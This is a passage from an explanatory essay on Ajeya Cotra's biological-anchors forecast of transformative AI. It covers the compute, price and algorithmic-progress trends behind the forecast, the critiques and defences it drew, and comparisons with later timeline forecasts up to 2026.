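Cotra also made a correction for amounts of computing that companies could already afford. AlphaStar's training cost about $1 million, and she reasoned that if a few times more computing had been enough for transformative AI, some company would have bought it. She ruled out everything below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 1e28. The correction depends on companies having recognised the opportunity, which seems doubtful because few people had considered such a training run.

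### From training compute to a date

The forecast then depends on three trends. The research group Epoch AI, in its 2022 summary of the model, lists them as follows:

- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude.
- Better algorithms halve the training compute needed every two to three years.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

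Cotra estimated algorithmic progress from image recognition, where the computing needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers had worked directly on the image recognition benchmark and cannot practise on transformative AI in the same way. In her forecast, the computing requirement halved every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She also limited the total improvement to between two and five orders of magnitude. Her limit on spending came from government projects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

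A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how the trends combine. Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion and a dollar to buy about 4e17 FLOP, for a total of 4e26 FLOP. The anchor requires 3e34 FLOP, or 75 million times as much, so closing the gap takes about 26 doublings. Cheaper computing supplies 0.4 doublings a year, higher spending 0.5 and better algorithms 0.5. At 1.4 doublings a year, the gap closes in 19 years, around 2044. Her model gives a somewhat later date because all three trends slow down as they approach their limits.

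Cotra did this for the whole range of each anchor and added up the results using her weights. As Epoch AI reports, the model gave these probabilities:

| Year | Probability that a transformative model is affordable |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% |
| 2031 | 10% |
| 2050 | 47% |
| 2052 | 50% |
| 2100 | 78% |

These are probabilities that somebody could afford the training run, not that somebody would have built the system. Data might run short or governments might restrict the work, but someone might also find a cheaper method. Cotra guessed that these possibilities roughly cancelled out near the middle of the forecast and rounded the median to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

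### The cost of simulating a world

The evolution anchor counts only the computation done by animals' brains. Anyone repeating evolution on computers would also have to simulate an environment for the animals to live in. If that takes more computation than simulating the brains, the estimate of 1e41 FLOP is too low.

Cotra assumed that running the model would account for most of the computing used in training. This is clearly true for models trained on text or images. She thought it likely but not certain for models trained in simulated worlds, since programs that play video games used roughly as much computing as the games themselves.

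Simulating the environment for evolution takes more or less computation depending on how much detail the animals need. Cotra estimates that their brains together use 1e25 FLOP/s, so another 4e24 for the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that would provide about 1e12 FLOP/s for every 10-by-10-metre square, roughly what a good graphics card can do, but only 4,000 FLOP/s for each worm. Giving every worm its own detailed surroundings, at 1e11 FLOP/s, would raise the total over the whole of evolution to about 1e48 FLOP.

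Nobody knows how simple a world can be and still produce intelligence. It might not need to resemble the Earth, and simple games played for a very long time might be enough. The objection is a good reason not to treat 1e41 as a safe upper limit. But it has very little effect on the median date, because the evolution anchor has a weight of only 10% and even its original median barely becomes affordable by 2100.

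### Putting Moravec's figure into the model

If Cotra had started from Moravec's 1e14 and kept her other assumptions, the lifetime anchor would fall tenfold, because it multiplies the brain's speed by a fixed number of seconds. The genome anchor would also fall tenfold, because its number of parameters comes from the genome and would stay the same.

The three neural-network anchors would fall further. A tenfold smaller F also means a tenfold smaller P, and a smaller model needs fewer examples, so the total would fall by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63, which Cotra rounds to two orders of magnitude. The evolution anchor uses the worm's computing power, so it would stay the same unless the lower figure for the brain came from assuming that every synapse does less computing, which would lower the worm's figure too.

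| Anchor | Median from 1e15 | Median from 1e14 | Years earlier, with all trends at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before the correction | 1e27 | 1e26 | 2.8 |
| Short-horizon network | 1e31 | 2e29 | 4.8 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3e32 | 2.7 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3e34 | 5e32 | 4.3 |
| Long-horizon network | 1e38 | 2e36 | 4.3 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 1e41 | 0 |

A 63-fold reduction removes the need for six doublings, which take 4.3 years at Cotra's rate of 1.4 doublings a year. In her model, spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s and afterwards grows only with the economy, so six doublings then take six to eight years, and more than 13 once algorithms have also stopped improving. The median of 2052 might therefore move five to ten years earlier, but finding the exact figure would require rerunning the model.

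The lifetime anchor would gain less than the table suggests, because by Cotra's reasoning a smaller brain figure makes this anchor less believable. With a median of 1e26, much more of its range would fall among the amounts of computation that she had ruled out or marked down because companies could already afford them.

A larger change may also be justified. Cotra raised the estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold because human designs are less efficient than natural ones. Moravec's figure came from existing programs written by people, so it arguably already includes that inefficiency. If 1e14 replaces Cotra's 1e16 for the finished model, the neural-network anchors fall about 4,000-fold, which brings the date forward by eight to ten years with all trends at full speed. Even a 4,000-fold fall is small compared with the uncertainty about the horizon, since the medians for the short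 and long horizons differ by a factor of ten million.

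## How the forecasts turned out and what critics made of them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the prospects and dangers of AI since the 1990s, thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) makes the case through an imaginary conversation in which he argues with Moravec in 1988 and with Open Philanthropy in 2020. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a human mind.

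### The 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky argues that brains and chips use computation as differently as they use energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude from this that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparing FLOP/s seems more reasonable only because we know so little about how a brain, or a future AI, turns computation into thought.

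Yudkowsky says that to put a date on AGI, a forecaster would need to know how much computing power will be available, how fast people are learning to build minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at any given level of that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first but nothing for the other two. In Yudkowsky's account, later forecasters didn't supply the missing information and only changed the biological quantity. Around 2006, somebody online replaced the computation needed to run one brain with all the computation in evolution, about 1e43 operations. Cotra then put most of her weight on the computation needed to train a brain-sized network.

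Cotra allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the training compute needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied this rate to the past. It implied that methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the compute. It also implied that 2006 methods could match any AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much. He found this absurd because the neural networks of 2006 stopped improving when researchers made them much deeper.

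Computer chess gives his objection some support. Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, described experiments with old and new chess programs in the comments under the essay. A modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing that the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more by this measure. But Christiano added that software matters far more if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because the old programs basically can't be scaled up that far. AGI is also beyond the reach of older methods, so it looks more like the 2015 case.

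Carl Shulman, another AI forecasting researcher, defended the attention to hardware. The computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he thought computing power explained more of the progress. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a steady number of researchers can still produce a growing stock of ideas. Shulman's argument is a good reason to include computing power in a forecast, but it doesn't show that AGI should arrive when computers match an estimate of the brain's computing power.

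### An upper limit instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's method, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended it as a way to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive. He argued that if a method requiring a lot of computing would work, transformative AI should need no more computing than that, and someone may well find a method that needs less. In the discussion under his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he granted that the comparisons with biology were loose, but he did not think that a difference between evolution and human research refutes the guess that human research will need no more computation than evolution did.

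Kosoy described one set of conditions under which this guess would be right. Whenever more computing power becomes available, researchers must soon find the best method for using it, and evolution must not have found a method that human researchers can't. AI would then match the brain when it has the same computing power, or sooner if evolution's method was not the best. Kosoy also pointed out that the argument doesn't support Cotra's neural-network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, because they assume the training methods of 2020, which might stop improving long before they produce a human-level system.

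Yudkowsky made a similar point about the upper limit. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level people expected of GPT-4. That now looks wrong, because AI systems have gone far beyond that level and still rely on large neural networks. Since 2024, however, developers have also improved them by letting them compute for longer before they answer.

Yudkowsky also addressed an inconsistency in his position, which was that he could not easily claim to know Cotra's date was too late if her calculation sets no upper limit. He wrote this objection as though Open Philanthropy were making it, and conceded that there was "some justice" in it. He replied that the calculation provides very little information about when AGI will arrive, and that he expected AGI earlier for other reasons.

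Karnofsky's defence also weakens the case for Cotra's median of 2052. Cotra thought that the errors in either direction roughly cancelled out, whereas an upper limit gives a date by which transformative AI should have arrived. If the anchors only set upper limits, using 2052 as a central estimate requires a separate argument about methods that need less compute.

### What Moravec forecast for 2010

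Yudkowsky also relied on Moravec's record. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec predicts "strong AI" for about 2010, which would mean the earliest of these forecasts clearly failed. Christiano called this a misreading, and Shulman thought the dialogue treated Moravec unfairly.

The wording of *Mind Children* supports them. The sentence about 2010 begins "If this rate of improvement were to continue into the next century", and its subject is "the 10 teraops required for a humanlike computer". The book gives later dates for machines that are actually as capable as people. One commenter quoted the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. Another passage describes robots that would work alongside people "in half a century", or 2038, with reasoning far better than ours and senses and movement about equal to ours.

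Yudkowsky replied that Moravec may have updated his argument by 1998, after seeing ten more years go by. But all these quotations come from the 1988 book. The forecast for 2010 was about hardware, and Yudkowsky himself says Moravec nearly got it right. The claim that the method has always failed depends on this history, unlike the 20-watt objection.

Shulman thought Moravec's method was "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". Computers had improved more slowly than Moravec expected and AI was years behind his forecasts, but the AI boom had come when computing power was roughly in the range he had pointed to.

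### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky was also suspicious because Cotra's rounded median of 2050 was exactly thirty years from her report. The writer Charles Platt had observed that people who forecast AI always put it about thirty years ahead. Yudkowsky suggested that thirty years simply sounds reasonable, and that a model with enough adjustable numbers will produce whatever sounds reasonable.

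"Platt's law" is a fair warning about a forecast that depends on so many judgements, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong. In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue, Open Philanthropy replies that the same method would also have given a date of about 2050 if applied in earlier years. The law's thirty years doesn't fit Moravec's 40 to 50 years very well either, and many recent forecasts are much shorter.

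Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed the dispute in 2022 and left it open. He titled his review "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work", after the subtitle of Yudkowsky's essay, "The Trick That Never Works". Alexander also reported that Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

### How Cotra's own dates moved

Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). In October 2025 she told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that she expected that in the early 2030s AI would beat the best human experts at any task they can do remotely on a computer.

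Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how hard it is to predict even one year ahead. She now works at METR, which measures the "time horizon" of AI systems, meaning the length of task, in human expert time, that a system completes about half the time. In January she guessed that the best time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 and thought this much more likely within three to five years.

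METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is close to Cotra's January guess, but METR used new and harder tasks, so the figure doesn't show that her revision was wrong.

### Was it the algorithms?

In a 2026 post, Alexander attributes Cotra's late date mainly to her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's data put the gain at about 200% a year, a tripling. Computing power for the largest training runs also grew 3.6-fold a year, so the two gains combined increased effective computing power 10.7-fold a year. John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got a date of 2030.

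Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She based her rate on how quickly the computation needed to match 2012 image-recognition accuracy had fallen, and Alexander explains that progress on such an easy target is slower than progress at the frontier. She then reduced the rate further for transformative AI. Without that reduction it would have been about 1.7-fold a year, still far below threefold, so the choice of target caused more of the error than the reduction did.

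The medium-horizon anchor gives a rough test of this diagnosis. In 2025 the gap between the training compute it requires and the largest run Cotra expected was 26 doublings, before counting any better algorithms since 2020. Subtracting five years of algorithmic gains and dividing what remains by the combined yearly rate gives these dates:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | With Cotra's trends in spending and prices | With computing growing 3.6-fold a year |
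|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (Cotra's rate for this anchor) | 2042 | 2035 |
| 3-fold | 2032 | 2030 |
| 6-fold | 2029 | 2028 |

Changing the algorithmic rate from 1.4-fold to threefold brings the date forward by ten years, more than faster growth in computing does on its own. That supports Alexander. But the table leaves out Cotra's limits, including her cap of five orders of magnitude on total algorithmic progress. Under that cap, and with her own trends in spending and prices, even instant algorithmic progress could not bring the date before about 2036. If the faster rate continues, setting the cap so low was a second mistake.

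The sixfold row comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), which estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. This estimate puts Cotra's error in the same direction as Alexander did, but makes it larger. The exact rate remains very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some assumptions could move certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured gain may come from better training data, or from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger.

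If so, Yudkowsky was right to doubt that algorithmic progress consists of steadily reducing the computing power a fixed method needs. He had also singled out this part of Cotra's model as an adjustable number that nobody knew well. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that it rested on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research correctly guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed.

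Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting AGI well before 2050, though he sees no sign so far of the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky thought might bring it. He also finds it encouraging that correcting a couple of numbers in the model produces a date of 2030. That date matches current opinion, but nobody can yet say whether the corrected model is accurate, because AGI hasn't been built.

### Where today's training runs fall

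Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. That limit is a tenth of the lifetime anchor's original median and a hundred-thousandth of the short-horizon anchor's.

The anchors assume the methods of 2020, however, and algorithms have since improved, so each FLOP now achieves more. If efficiency tripled every year for six years, 1e26 FLOP would be equivalent to about 7e28 in 2020 terms, above the lifetime anchor's corrected median of 1e28. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, it would be equivalent to about 5e30, half the short-horizon median. The larger anchors remain untested, but the lifetime anchor was probably too low, because AI has not yet raised economic growth to 30%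 a year. Cotra already thought it was too low and gave it a weight of only 5%.

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing went into Claude models. Alexander had credited the improvement since 2020 mainly to giant data centres. If outsiders have overestimated computing at other companies too, algorithms account for even more of the improvement than he attributed to them.

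Alexander uses METR's results to rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't transformative. This confuses the length of the tasks a finished system can complete, which METR measures, with the length of each example during training, which is Cotra's horizon. A system that learns from short examples might still be able to carry out long tasks.

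### Forecasts in 2026

Some forecasters have stopped using the brain to set the target. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still measures progress in computing adjusted for better algorithms, but it now uses METR's time horizons to determine how much progress an automated programmer would require (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). This avoids the 20-watt objection, although forecasters still have to decide what time horizon is long enough. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for such a programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028.

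Other forecasts still fall close to Cotra's original date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin his median was 2038. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is at the early end, with a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

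| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | An AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming | Median mid-2028 |
| Cotra, in 2025 | AI beats the best humans at any remote computer task | Early 2030s |
| Ord | AI could take over the world and at least doubles the pace of science | Median 2038 |
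| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians 2047 and 2050 |
| Cotra, in 2020 | Somebody can afford to train transformative AI | Median 2052 |

Legg and the panel differ largely because they were asked to date different milestones. An AI could do everything a typical person can do mentally and still be worse than a very good tax lawyer, but the panel's milestone requires it to outperform the experts in every such occupation. The panel members also gave their dates assuming that this will happen by 2100, so anyone who doubts that would put the median later. On the other hand, they answered in April and May 2026, before the progress of the following months. Their medians show that some informed people still expect a date around 2050, but they don't confirm Cotra's calculation, which forecast when a training run would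 become affordable.
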